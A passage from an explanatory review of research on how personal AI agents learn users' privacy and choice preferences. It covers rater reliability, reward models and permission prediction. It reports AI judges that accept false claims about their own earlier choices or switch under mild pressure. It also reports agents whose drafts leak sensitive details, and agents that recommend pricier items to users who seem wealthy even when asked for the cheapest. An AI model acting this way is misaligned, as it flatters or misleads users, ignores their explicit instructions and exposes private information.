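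The paper also recommends surveying a small number of people about what they really want, learning how their answers relate to their behaviour, and applying the result to similar users. A survey might find that 50-year-old pantry owners regret eating crisps but 18-year-old athletes don't. This is much cheaper than surveying everyone, but it assumes that the survey answers reflect what people really want. That may be reasonable for food. For privacy, the two prices differ so much that the wording of the survey could determine the result.

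Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues admit that most of the methods they call for do not exist yet, including any that combine psychological models with machine learning to infer one person's preferences. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that designers need to account for psychology, because algorithms trained on behaviour miss people's preferences whenever biases affect their decisions.

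Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose that an algorithm could act as a "thought partner" that helps each person work out what they want. They argue that leaving choices alone does little about mistakes, while nudging everyone towards one option neglects differences between people. For example, an agent might show its user that they refuse tracking when the button for refusing is visible and accept it when that button is hidden, then ask which answer they would like it to give.

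## Experiments in which people instruct or rate an AI

An agent can learn how its user wants to handle tracking requests by asking the user to write a rule, or by inferring one from the user's answers to a few requests. Researchers have compared these two methods in a simpler setting, where people choose between gambles for real money.

### Telling an AI what to choose, or showing it

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang analysed the answers of 267 adults in the United States. Each person first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their own choices as they wrote. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, received the instructions, and another received the 13 choices. Finally, each person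 chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that these choices would be used to test the two agents. The agents' choices could decide a person's bonus payment, so people had a reason to write good instructions.

The agent given a person's past choices predicted 74% of their new choices, and the agent given their written instructions predicted 71%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand such experiments. An agent that knew nothing about the person predicted 65%, so the instructions added only six percentage points and the choices added nine. Two choices from the less obvious pairs were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

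Ellis and Huang attribute the problem mostly to how people write instructions. They had Claude write instructions from each person's 13 choices, and an agent that followed these got 73% right. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as people's own and referred much more often to expected value, while people tended to write about the highest prize or the best chance. Instructions written by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, worked no better than people's own.

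Showing an agent their choices instead of giving it instructions helped people most when those choices broke the standard economic rules for handling risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but then prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair just divides both chances by four, so under the standard theory the preference should not reverse. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four similar reversals in each person's choices. Among people with none, the two agents did about equally well. Each reversal went with a 2.6-point drop in accuracy for the agent given choices and a 4.1-point drop for the agent given instructions. Someone with all four would gain about seven points from showing choices instead of giving instructions.

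People were bad at telling whether an agent based on their choices or one based on their instructions would suit them better. Choices worked better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, while the rest saw no difference. When Ellis and Huang asked everyone to pick one of the two agents, 44% of the people for whom it mattered picked the worse one, which is not clearly better than chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to be more accurate, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong expectations. A personal agent therefore can't rely on its user to know whether a settings page or a record of past choices would serve them better. Some users may still have a good reason to prefer written instructions, which they can read and change.

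### An advantage in the scoring

Ellis and Huang counted an agent as correct if it matched the person's later choices, and they designed the later lotteries to resemble the earlier ones in structure. This favours the agent that saw the earlier choices, because it can copy a person's mistakes as well as their preferences. For example, someone might write "pick whichever pays more on average" because they think that is the sensible way to choose, but then keep taking the safer lottery. An agent that followed the instruction would lose points whenever the safer lottery paid less on average.

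Claude's instructions do not solve this problem, since Claude wrote them from the same choices. Their success shows that text can carry the information in a set of choices, but not whether people described their preferences badly or described preferences they did not act on. The same doubt applies to people with many reversals. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people want more complicated things, which are harder to put into words. But people with many reversals may instead have written down a consistent rule and then broken it, in which case the instructions would score worst for the people whose choices are least reliable.

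The easiest pairs give some support to Ellis and Huang. In these, one lottery was better in every respect or paid much more on average, so copying people's mistakes can't have helped much. The agent given the choices still got 99% right, compared with 95% for the agent given written instructions. Some of those instructions must have led the agent to lotteries that hardly anyone would want. However, each set had only two such pairs.

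A fairer test would show people the cases where the two agents disagreed, explain the difference, and ask which choice they would stand by. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when temptation or a wish to look good makes a person's choices differ from what they say, it may be unclear what the person truly prefers.

Current models resolve these conflicts differently. Ellis and Huang gave some agents both the instructions and the choices. When the two implied different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang attribute this difference to the companies' training methods, which is plausible, but they did not test it. A user who switched from one assistant to the other could get different decisions even if their preferences had not changed.

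### Stated priorities and the answers people reward

An AI's answer gives people much more to react to than a lottery, which has only a few numerical features. People who rate these answers may not notice what they are reacting to. Chen and colleagues studied this with PRISM, a public data set from late 2023. Participants first rated how important seven attributes of AI responses were to them, from 0 to 100. They then held about six conversations each with language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 of these answers.

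Nearly everyone rated nearly every attribute as important, as people also do when asked general questions about privacy. The average importance was 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factual accuracy and 87 for good writing. Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether people gave higher scores to answers that had more of the attributes they had rated above their own average. The result depended on how the researchers measured the attribute.

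| How the researchers measured an attribute | Extra points from people who gave it higher priority |
|---|---|
| One feature of the text, such as the density of numbers and names for factual accuracy | 0.00 |
| Twelve text features, weighted by how well they predicted readers' impressions | 0.33 |
| Other people's impressions of the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

The points apply when both the person's priority and the measured attribute are one standard deviation higher. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the first and last rows in about one in 500 such studies. The middle row is not clearly different from either. Even 0.85 points is a small effect compared with that of length, which the survey never asked about. The average rater gave 5.56 more points to an answer one standard deviation longer than the others.

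People who cared about creativity tended to prefer models that others found creative, but not answers with a more varied vocabulary, which was the text measure of creativity. Most of the text measures were poor, so the first row does not show that people don't know what they want. For example, phrases urging caution were almost unrelated to whether readers found an answer safe. An answer's length predicted whether readers found it factual better than the numbers and names in it did.

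The last row has weaknesses too. It describes 21 models rather than individual answers, and a model that did well on one attribute usually did well on all of them. When Chen and colleagues checked for this by pairing each priority with the wrong attribute, the effect disappeared. But an average of many people's impressions is also less noisy than a word count from a single answer, which could explain part of the last row's advantage.

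Some people asked for shorter or longer answers in their written comments, and these specific requests were more informative about length than their relative priorities among the seven attributes. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones, while the relative priorities did not predict this at all. Narrow questions were also more informative than broad ones in the privacy surveys. An agent would probably learn more by asking "Was that answer too long?" than by asking how much its user values clarity.

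Chen and colleagues found that a person's comments and stated priorities did little to help predict that person's ratings. A model with no information about individuals ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding a person's comments from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and adding their stated priorities did not raise it detectably. A better general model, still without personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. People seemed to differ in lasting ways, especially in how much they liked long answers, but six conversations were too few to measure one person's tastes. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half, the tastes they estimated from one half were almost unrelated to those from the other.

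In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they brought back 530 of the same people two years later. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. Two of the models had received extra training on the PRISM ratings, and people preferred both to an ordinary model and to one that had only a written description of the user. But the model that adapted to each person's own ratings did barely better than the one that learned from everyone's. The personal ratings were two years old, so fresher ones might have helped more.

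For the general quality of answers, an agent may do nearly as well by learning what most people like as by learning what each person likes. Privacy is probably different, because in the American experiment on consent banners some users strongly favoured accepting cookies and others strongly favoured rejecting them. An agent that followed the majority would be wrong about many people. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues viewed methods that ask people for their preferences more favourably than methods that infer them from demographics or chat history, which is a reason to ask even when the gain in accuracy is small.

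### Raters who do not recognise their own choices

All these methods assume that a rating records something the rater wanted. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice if their choice was reversed. Fifty people each picked the better AI response in 20 pairs. After half of the pairs, the next page asked them to justify their choice. On four of these ten pages, the response shown as their choice was the one they had rejected.

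When raters were shown the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, they objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters never objected. One rater had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, but after the swap praised the accuracy of the other response, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and they first found it with photographs of faces, where people noticed 13% of the swaps.

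The 91% does not mean that the original choices were arbitrary. The page showed one response with no label and nothing to compare it with, so a rater could notice the swap only by remembering the text, and people can forget a response they had good reason to pick. Some raters also noticed swaps without saying so. In all, 40% showed some awareness of them, and nine people described the trick in a final questionnaire without ever having objected. The swaps themselves did not put any wrong labels into the data, because Wu's system recorded every choice before the swap.

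The result is stronger evidence against trusting people's explanations than against trusting their choices. An agent that asks "why did you accept tracking on this site?" may get a reason the user has just made up. The agent should also be careful when it tells users what they chose before. Wu cites earlier experiments in which false feedback about a choice affected what people chose later, so an agent with a faulty record could lead users to prefer what it wrongly says they chose.

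Some developers use AI judges in place of human raters, and Wu tested 15 such models, all from 2025 or earlier. After a model picked a response, Wu calmly told it that it had picked the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the error, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. The models had an easier task than the people because their earlier answer was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models give only their choice, without reasons, four accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still caught nearly every error.

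Mild pressure was much more effective than false information at changing models' choices. When Wu said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched to it about 91% of the time. Wu did not put people under the same pressure, so we can't say whether they would have resisted it better.

A confident AI judge could still be wrong about what a particular user prefers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one of which drew on stored information about them. When the AI writing the personalised answer was simply told to use that information where relevant, people preferred that answer 39% of the time and the other one 42% of the time. An AI judge that could see the same information predicted only 59.6% of their clear preferences, hardly better than always guessing the more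 popular type of answer. AI judges also chose the personalised answers more often than the users did.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured the effect of wrong labels by training reward models on a public set of 160,800 comparisons with some labels flipped at random. Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the average difference in score between the preferred and the rejected response in a small model. The same drop in a larger model required flipping 32.6%. The share of test pairs that the models ranked correctly hardly changed at first, falling by only 0.9 percentage points in the small model when 10% of the labels were flipped. Wu concludes that the usual accuracy check does not detect the damage.

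That is partly right, but a smaller difference in score is not always harmful. In the noisy-choice formula, the difference represents how reliably people pick the better response. If raters prefer one response 90% of the time and someone flips 16.3% of the labels, the data will favour that response only 77% of the time, and the difference in score will fall from 2.2 to 1.2. The better response still scores higher, and the smaller difference correctly reflects less reliable data.

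Errors about close calls are more worrying. The reward models learned almost nothing when Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in score, but still learned most of what they otherwise would have when Wu flipped the 30% with the largest differences. People are probably least sure about the close pairs, but they would still get some of them right, whereas Wu flipped them all.

Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses. With half the labels flipped, the labels contained no information and, as expected, the choice was no better than random. But the model's score for its choice kept rising as the number of responses increased, so a developer who looked only at that score would have thought the system was working.

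### Settled preferences and answers made up on the spot

Random flips are a poor imitation of real raters, whose errors may depend on the question and on how someone asks it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, divide ratings into four kinds:

- **Non-attitudes.** The rater has no opinion and answers because the task requires it.
- **Constructed preferences.** The rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and might form a different one next time.
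- **Measurement artifacts.** The rater misread the response or misunderstood the task.
- **Genuine preferences.** The rater has a real view, which usually stays the same over time and under different wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating some questions later and rewording others. Answers that change over time suggest that the rater had no opinion, and answers that change with the wording suggest that the rater formed an opinion on the spot.

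An analysis of PRISM found 44 cases in which a person had rated the same response to the same message more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. It classed 57% of these as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive.

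These percentages do not show how common such ratings are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases for being inconsistent. The scores also can't separate the first two kinds. The researchers classed the greeting as a non-attitude because they could not imagine anyone having a real preference about it. That judgement is reasonable, but it is based on the content, not on the scores. The person may also have been comparing the greeting with whatever responses appeared next to it.

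The paper tested the effect of wording with PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. It compared each person's scores on three pairs of requests that a single researcher had judged to be equivalent. The two scores differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale in 16.7% of the comparisons, and by no more than 15 in 70.8%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Some readers would disagree that the paired requests were equivalent. In one pair, one request asked about the degrees of a bank's senior executives and the other asked where its chief executive went to college. The paper's additional survey on wording had only 15 participants and two pairs of questions, so it adds very little.

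Two of the larger estimates are less convincing. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of similar items, but these seem to include different responses to the same message, which a careful rater should score differently. They also report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. They measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied within one theme, compared with random sets of requests, so someone who scored a theme's mild requests low and its severe ones high could count as inconsistent. The remaining raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and they may simply have drawn fewer distinctions between requests.

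A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a more direct estimate because the researchers did not select cases for being inconsistent. Ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated 73.9% of the preferences they had called strong and 58.6% of those they had called slight. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance.

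### Checking answers before learning from them

The studies suggest three checks that an agent or its developer could use, and each has a different blind spot.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the same question again later | Answers with no settled view behind them | Habits and mistakes that repeat |
| Changing the wording or layout | Answers that depend on the frame | Biases that every version shares |
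| Recording how strong the preference is | Close calls that may change | Strong preferences based on a mistake |

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% to 8% of the items would raise the cost of collecting ratings by 5% to 10%, or by 15% to 25% if reworded items were also added. They recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per rater to judge each rater's consistency. A company can pay raters for this, but a personal agent has only one user, who would find it tedious to answer 20 questions twice. The agent could repeat questions only for decisions with lasting consequences, such as sharing medical records.

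Changing the frame is easier for an agent because it requires no extra questions. The agent can randomize the order of the options each time it asks and check whether the answers change with it. This would also meet a condition of Goldin and Reck's method that websites rarely meet.

Recording the strength of a preference takes even less effort, since the user can indicate it with the same click. The researchers who ran the three-day test later trained their reward model only on strong preferences, which left them with 291 of 821 judgements. A personal agent has too little data to throw away that much, so it would do better to give slight preferences less weight. Wu also suggests having people decide on their criteria before they choose, which is closer to the dialogues that researchers use to deepen people's answers.

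All three checks can miss a difference in interpretation. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can be consistent while answering a different question.

### What a rating is for

Whether an unstable answer should count also depends on why someone asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater can have.

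Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI's researchers described the raters for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, this way, and they preferred applicants who agreed with them. Designers can overrule a rating they disagree with. Under *evidence*, ratings help designers learn, for example, whether a medical claim is true or whether a community finds a phrase offensive. Under *authority*, raters have a right to decide, and designers should accept the decision even when they disagree with it.

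These roles call for different treatment of disagreement. Disagreement about whether a dose of medicine is safe suggests that someone is wrong, so designers should look for expert raters. When the question is what a community finds offensive, the disagreement is part of the answer, and averaging the ratings would lose information. For politically controversial questions, Coyne favours giving authority to a representative group. Designers would defeat the purpose if they then removed the people who disagreed with them. Many instructions to raters do not specify which role applies. Coyne's example is asking raters to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves them to guess whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own views.

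Coyne writes about paid raters and doubts that a single rater has any authority just for being one. The user of a personal agent owns the data and accounts involved, so they are exercising authority when they tell the agent not to give their address to shops. The agent should follow that instruction even if the user said something different last week, though the change may be a good reason to check that they meant it. When the user says that a website seems trustworthy, they are offering evidence, which the agent can weigh against what it knows about the site. A paid rater's approval of how an assistant handled somebody else's address is even weaker evidence of what this user might want.

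## Studies of agents that decide for a user

An agent that handles a user's accounts will keep getting requests that the user has never answered, such as a travel site asking for a passport number or a fitness app asking for an employer's name. The agent can try to predict the user's answer, and researchers have tested these predictions by comparing them with what people say they would allow.

### Predicting permissions

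In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could pass certain data to a tool, such as a social security number to a tax program. They could say yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time. In five questions, the assistant also asked for data the task did not require.

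Participants shared much of this unnecessary data, which Wu and colleagues call *over-permissioning*. They call refusing data that a task requires *under-permissioning*. Only 3% of participants never over-permissioned, and only 9% never under-permissioned. When the assistant asked for unnecessary data, participants shared it about 78% of the time if they believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time even if they recognised that it was not.

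The labels for over-sharing and under-permissioning compare a participant's answer with what the tool needs, not with what the participant wants, so neither means that the participant made a mistake. Participants over-shared the name of their online workspace in 88.9% of cases, but many of them may not have minded. They withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time. Wu and colleagues interpret such refusals as deliberate, partly because the people who withheld sensitive data had often named the same area of life as a privacy concern. If the refusals are deliberate, an agent that overrode them would share data its user wanted to protect.

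Wu and colleagues then built a system to predict the answers. One part gives a language model a person's age, education, sex, attitudes to privacy and AI, and earlier decisions. The other part uses *collaborative filtering*, a method that online shops use for recommendations. It finds people who made similar decisions and predicts that this person will agree with them. The final version also gives the language model the second part's most confident predictions.

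This combined system correctly predicted 85.1% of the answers it had not seen. The language model alone scored 84.4% and collaborative filtering alone 83.3%, so combining them improved on the language model by 0.7 percentage points. When the system had a person's profile but none of their earlier decisions, its accuracy fell to 66.9%. Approving every request would have scored 69.3%, because 5,244 of the 7,563 answers in the test were approvals. The profile still carried some information, since the person would have allowed 83% of the requests the system approved using it. Adding the person's decisions from one to four earlier questions raised accuracy to 77.7%.

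At 85.1% accuracy, the system would make about 15 mistakes in 100 requests. In about ten of them, it would withhold something the user was happy to share, and in the other five it would share something the user did not want to share. Wu and colleagues could reduce these mistakes by letting the system decide only when it was confident. With a strict confidence threshold, it decided only 25.9% of requests but was right on 94.4% of those. Out of 100 requests, it would then get one or two wrong and leave 74 to the user. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better under a strict threshold, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests, but it cannot handle types of data it has never seen.

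The easy predictions were mostly about harmless data. The system was always right about hobbies and fitness goals, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details, where it refused most of the requests that people would have allowed. Its accuracy also varied widely between people. It was 100% for 12.7% of participants, but only 49% for one participant who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

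The test also left out every answer where the participant told the assistant to check again next time. On average, people chose "always share" for 33.8% of the data and "never share" for 10.7%, so more than half of their answers were not permanent. The 85.1% therefore applies only to requests for which people gave a permanent answer. For the rest, the correct prediction would have been that the user wanted to be asked again.

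### Why the answers look stable

Wu and colleagues conclude that people's permission decisions are fairly consistent. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything within entertainment, and a similar share did so within smart-home control, compared with 32% to 44% in shopping, finance and travel. Their conclusion seems to conflict with the experiments in which a different default or layout changed many people's choices.

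The two findings are compatible because a person can answer consistently under one frame and still answer differently under another, and Wu and colleagues never varied the frame. All participants saw the same four options and the same warning that the assistant might ask for too much. They had also just answered questions about how much they valued privacy, which the researchers included to make them more cautious.

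The gift card experiment shows that a system's accuracy can be misleading when it is tested only on choices made in the same frame. A system trained on shoppers who started with the identified card would predict that everyone wants that card. It would be right about nine times in ten for shoppers who also started with that card, but less than half the time for those who started with the anonymous one.

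The accuracy figures also come from comparing people's answers to imagined requests with their other answers from the same 18-minute session, and no data was actually shared. If a participant clicked "always share" throughout to finish sooner, the system would predict their answers perfectly without learning anything about their wishes.

In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) found much less consistency when they asked about finer distinctions. They gave 169 people scenarios, drawn from a set of 60, in which someone breaks common privacy norms by passing on private information. For each scenario, participants judged nine versions of the same message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identification. In one scenario, the vaguest version was "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing version named the friend,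 Emily, and the support centre where she attended a meeting.

Guo and colleagues call a person's set of nine answers a privacy boundary, and they collected 1,650 of these. In about 72%, the person accepted some versions and rejected others. Two boundaries from the same person in different scenarios agreed on 64% of the answers on average, while boundaries from two different people in comparable conditions agreed on 59%. Random answers would have agreed on 50%. These scenarios were harder than most of those in Wu and colleagues' study, so the two studies are not directly comparable. But they suggest that a user who is predictable about film preferences may be much less predictable about which details of a friend's illness to mention.

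### When the agent does the sharing

Guo and colleagues also tested whether people accept the same messages from an AI agent as from a person. Half the participants imagined that the sender wrote and sent the message, and the other half imagined that the sender's AI assistant did so automatically. Each participant also took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about.

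Handing the task to an AI did not clearly change people's overall willingness to accept messages, but it made them less tolerant of names and other identifying details, whether the sender was sharing their own information or someone else's. People who imagined sharing their own information were about 24 percentage points less likely to accept a message containing their name if an AI sent it, at least for the two less detailed versions. Recipients became 28 to 30 points less accepting of named messages about the sender and 13 to 15 points less accepting of those about someone else. They also became 14 to 16 points more accepting of detailed messages about someone else that did not identify the person. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than the general finding about identifying details.

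The wording of the questions makes it somewhat unclear what the AI group objected to. Participants read that the assistant "automatically" shared the information, so they may have disliked the lack of a final check as well as the use of AI. They might have reacted differently to an assistant that wrote the message but let them press "send".

Delegating to an agent probably changes more than how a choice is framed, because a message that the agent sends by itself can go wrong in ways the user has no chance to correct. This matters to a developer who wants an agent to learn from a user's old emails. Those emails show what the user was willing to write personally, but the user may want an agent to leave out some of the names they included.

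Guo and colleagues warn that an agent should not decide what to disclose based only on a user's profile, past sharing or passive observation. They also argue that the user should not be the only authority over information that belongs to someone else. For example, a user can let an agent mention the user's own illness, but the user's permission alone is not enough for the agent to discuss a friend's illness.

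### Reasoning from earlier decisions

An agent could be more careful by acting only when an earlier decision clearly covers the new request. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIEL, a system that does this. Suppose a user once gave a bank their full social security number to open an account. If the same bank now asks for only part of the number for the same purpose, ARIEL infers that the user would agree. If the user had refused to give part of the number, ARIEL would infer that they would also refuse to give all of it.

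To make such comparisons, ARIEL must determine which requests are more demanding than others. For each user, a language model ranks types of data, from public facts up to medical records. It also ranks senders by their authority, recipients by how much the user trusts them, and purposes by how relevant and well protected they are. If the user allowed something to go to their parents but not to their friends, the model ranks parents higher for trust. Where the user's record has no such evidence, the model relies on what most people would think.

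When a new request arrives, ARIEL looks for earlier ones that differ from it in at most one respect. It then applies two rules:

- An earlier approval covers the new request if the new one is no more demanding.
- An earlier refusal covers the new request if the new one is at least as demanding.

Each earlier decision that covers the request counts as one vote, and ARIEL follows the majority. If there is a tie or no earlier decision applies, it asks the user.

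Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two existing surveys, one about smart-home assistants and the other about student records. For each person, the system used 60 answers to predict ten others. The researchers scored its approvals with F1, a measure that is high only if the system approves most of what the person would accept and little of what they would not. On the student records survey, ARIEL with GPT-5 scored 84.8%. GPT-5 alone, given the same earlier answers and the option to decline to decide, scored 74.4%. Flemings and colleagues describe the difference as a 40.6% reduction in error.

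Most of that improvement came from leaving out hard requests. ARIEL decided only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests, while GPT-5 alone decided 2,961. GPT-5 alone scored 82.0% on the 1,603 requests that ARIEL decided, so the logical rules added 2.8 points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the equivalent gain was 5.4 points on the student records and 0.2 points on the smart-home survey. But identifying requests that need more information from the user is useful in itself, and GPT-5 alone rarely did this.

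The tests also support learning about each user separately. On the smart-home survey, GPT-5 scored 27.1% for approvals when it relied on a general judgment of what is acceptable, and 79.0% when it was given the person's earlier answers. Personal information had made almost no difference when the subject was the general quality of an AI's responses. People seem to agree much more about what makes a good answer than about who may have their data.

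ARIEL's rankings can still be wrong. Flemings and colleagues give the example of someone who would rather tell a parent their social security number than their income, but would rather tell a friend their income than their social security number. No single ranking of data fits this person. Careless approvals are also a problem. If a user once lets an app have their medical records without reading the request, the first rule allows that app to have any less sensitive data on the same terms.

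### Contradictions in a user's record

The rules assume that a user's decisions are consistent, but some are not. One person in the smart-home survey refused to share their bank details with finance apps for making transactions, but accepted the same request without a stated purpose. ARIEL reasonably but wrongly predicted that the person would refuse the second request. Contradictions like this explained five of the 20 errors that Flemings and colleagues examined.

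Majority voting is a poor way to handle conflicting earlier decisions. If three earlier approvals and two refusals apply to a request, ARIEL approves it, whatever caused the disagreement. The user may have changed their mind after the approvals, in which case the two later refusals should count for more. They may have approved three times because the sites hid the "refuse" button. Or they may trust one bank and not another, a distinction the model missed when it ranked the banks.

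An agent that recorded the date and layout of each request could distinguish some of these cases. Flemings and colleagues mention that ARIEL could ask the user whenever earlier decisions conflict, which would be the better rule for data that the agent cannot get back once shared. The agent could show the user two of the conflicting decisions and ask which should apply. It should withhold the data until the user replies.

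ARIEL also can't detect that a user's preferences have changed if their old decisions all agree. Flemings and colleagues suggest that it could occasionally ask the user about a request it could have decided itself. Users might welcome this. In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) asked 116 Americans to judge nine ideas for privacy agents. Second place went to an agent that periodically checks in with the user and adjusts what they have already shared.

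### Approving a draft without noticing the leak

Asking the user helps only if the user notices what they are approving. In the message-writing experiment described earlier, nearly half of the 300 participants preferred an agent's draft that leaked sensitive details to their own, or thought the two were equally good. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), a later version of that study, examined why participants responded this way.

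Most participants compared the drafts' tone, detail and wording, or reacted to the idea of using AI for a personal message, rather than judging privacy. Only 28.3% chose their own draft and mentioned privacy as a reason. Some others chose their own for unrelated reasons, such as its more personal style, so they avoided the leak by luck. Before seeing the agent's draft, 15.3% of participants mentioned privacy among their worries about such agents. After the researchers pointed out the sensitive details, 36.7% did.

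People's own writing is also an imperfect guide to what they want. When participants wrote an update for their team at work, they included 42% of the details about their financial difficulties that they later rated as harmful to share. When they wrote to their mother about confidential work, the figure was 3%. An agent that copied its user's habits would repeat the financial disclosures to the team.

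The researchers chose agent drafts that contained every sensitive detail in the scenario, so the experiment measures how well people catch leaks, not how often agents cause them. The drafts also came from older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Participants had just written their own version to compare with the agent's, which most users of an agent don't do, so real users might catch even fewer leaks.

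An agent that treats an approved draft as evidence of what its user wants may conclude that the user is happy to disclose everything in the draft. But the user may have liked the draft despite a disclosure, or not noticed the disclosure. The agent could get a clearer answer by asking about the sensitive detail separately, for example, "This tells your team that you are short of money. Should I leave that in?"

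*Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar arrangement with 450 people, whose agents took part in a chat about work or a family trip. When an agent used personal data without regard to the user's privacy preferences, people became more worried and trusted it less. These effects were weaker when the agent asked only about messages that seemed sensitive, and sent the rest by itself, than when it asked about every message. Being asked selectively seems to have made people feel more in control. However, the experiment measured how people felt and not whether private information leaked, and people can feel in control while approving a message they would regret.

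### Recommendations based on inferred wealth

A user can read a draft before approving it, but may never find out what an agent left off a list of recommendations. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, September 2026) reported that personal agents recommend more expensive options to users who seem wealthy, sometimes even when the user has asked for the cheapest.

One study tested 13 models in about 325,000 trials with 32 invented users, all named Alex. The users differed in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each attribute had two possible values, and every combination occurred once, so each wealthy Alex had a poor counterpart who was the same in every other respect. The agent had to recommend five items from a fixed list of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans or computer science doctoral programmes. Prices were the same for every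 user.

The table shows the average price of the items recommended to the 16 wealthy users minus the average for the 16 poor ones, for agents that could look up the user's whole profile. Each figure is averaged over four kinds of request. A dash means the model invented too many items for the result to be reliable.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
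| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
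| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category with reliable results. The agents had no instructions to consider wealth and could have ignored the user's profile. The smallest models had some of the smallest gaps between wealthy and other users, but for different reasons. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30.2% of trials, while GPT-5-nano found them but made little use of them.

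Wealthy users accounted for most of the difference. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal information recommended flights that cost an average of $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor ones. The insurance they recommended cost $172 more per month for wealthy users and $14 less for poor ones, though the $14 difference could be due to chance.

A gap is not necessarily harmful when the user has only said "Find me a flight", since a wealthy user may well prefer a direct flight with a better seat. But a person's wealth indicates what they can afford, not what they want to spend. Their past flight choices would be better evidence, although the way the options were framed may have influenced those choices too.

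### When the profile conflicts with the instruction

Even when users asked for the cheapest flight, a request that leaves much less room for interpretation, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor users. This $208 gap was larger than its average gap over all requests. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

In one place, Priyanshu and colleagues describe the $208 as the amount by which a recommendation exceeded the cheapest option. It is actually the difference between the two groups. The cheapest flight listed cost $91, and each figure is an average of five recommendations, so even a perfect agent would average slightly above $91. But the five cheapest flights are the same for every user, so a gap this large means the agent was not following the instruction.

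Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap over all requests, but almost none when the user asked for the cheapest flight. It seems to have used the profile mainly when the instruction left the choice open, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used the profile even when the instruction did not leave the choice open. A single score for how strongly a model reacts to wealth would not show this difference, which matters more to the user than the size of the average gap.

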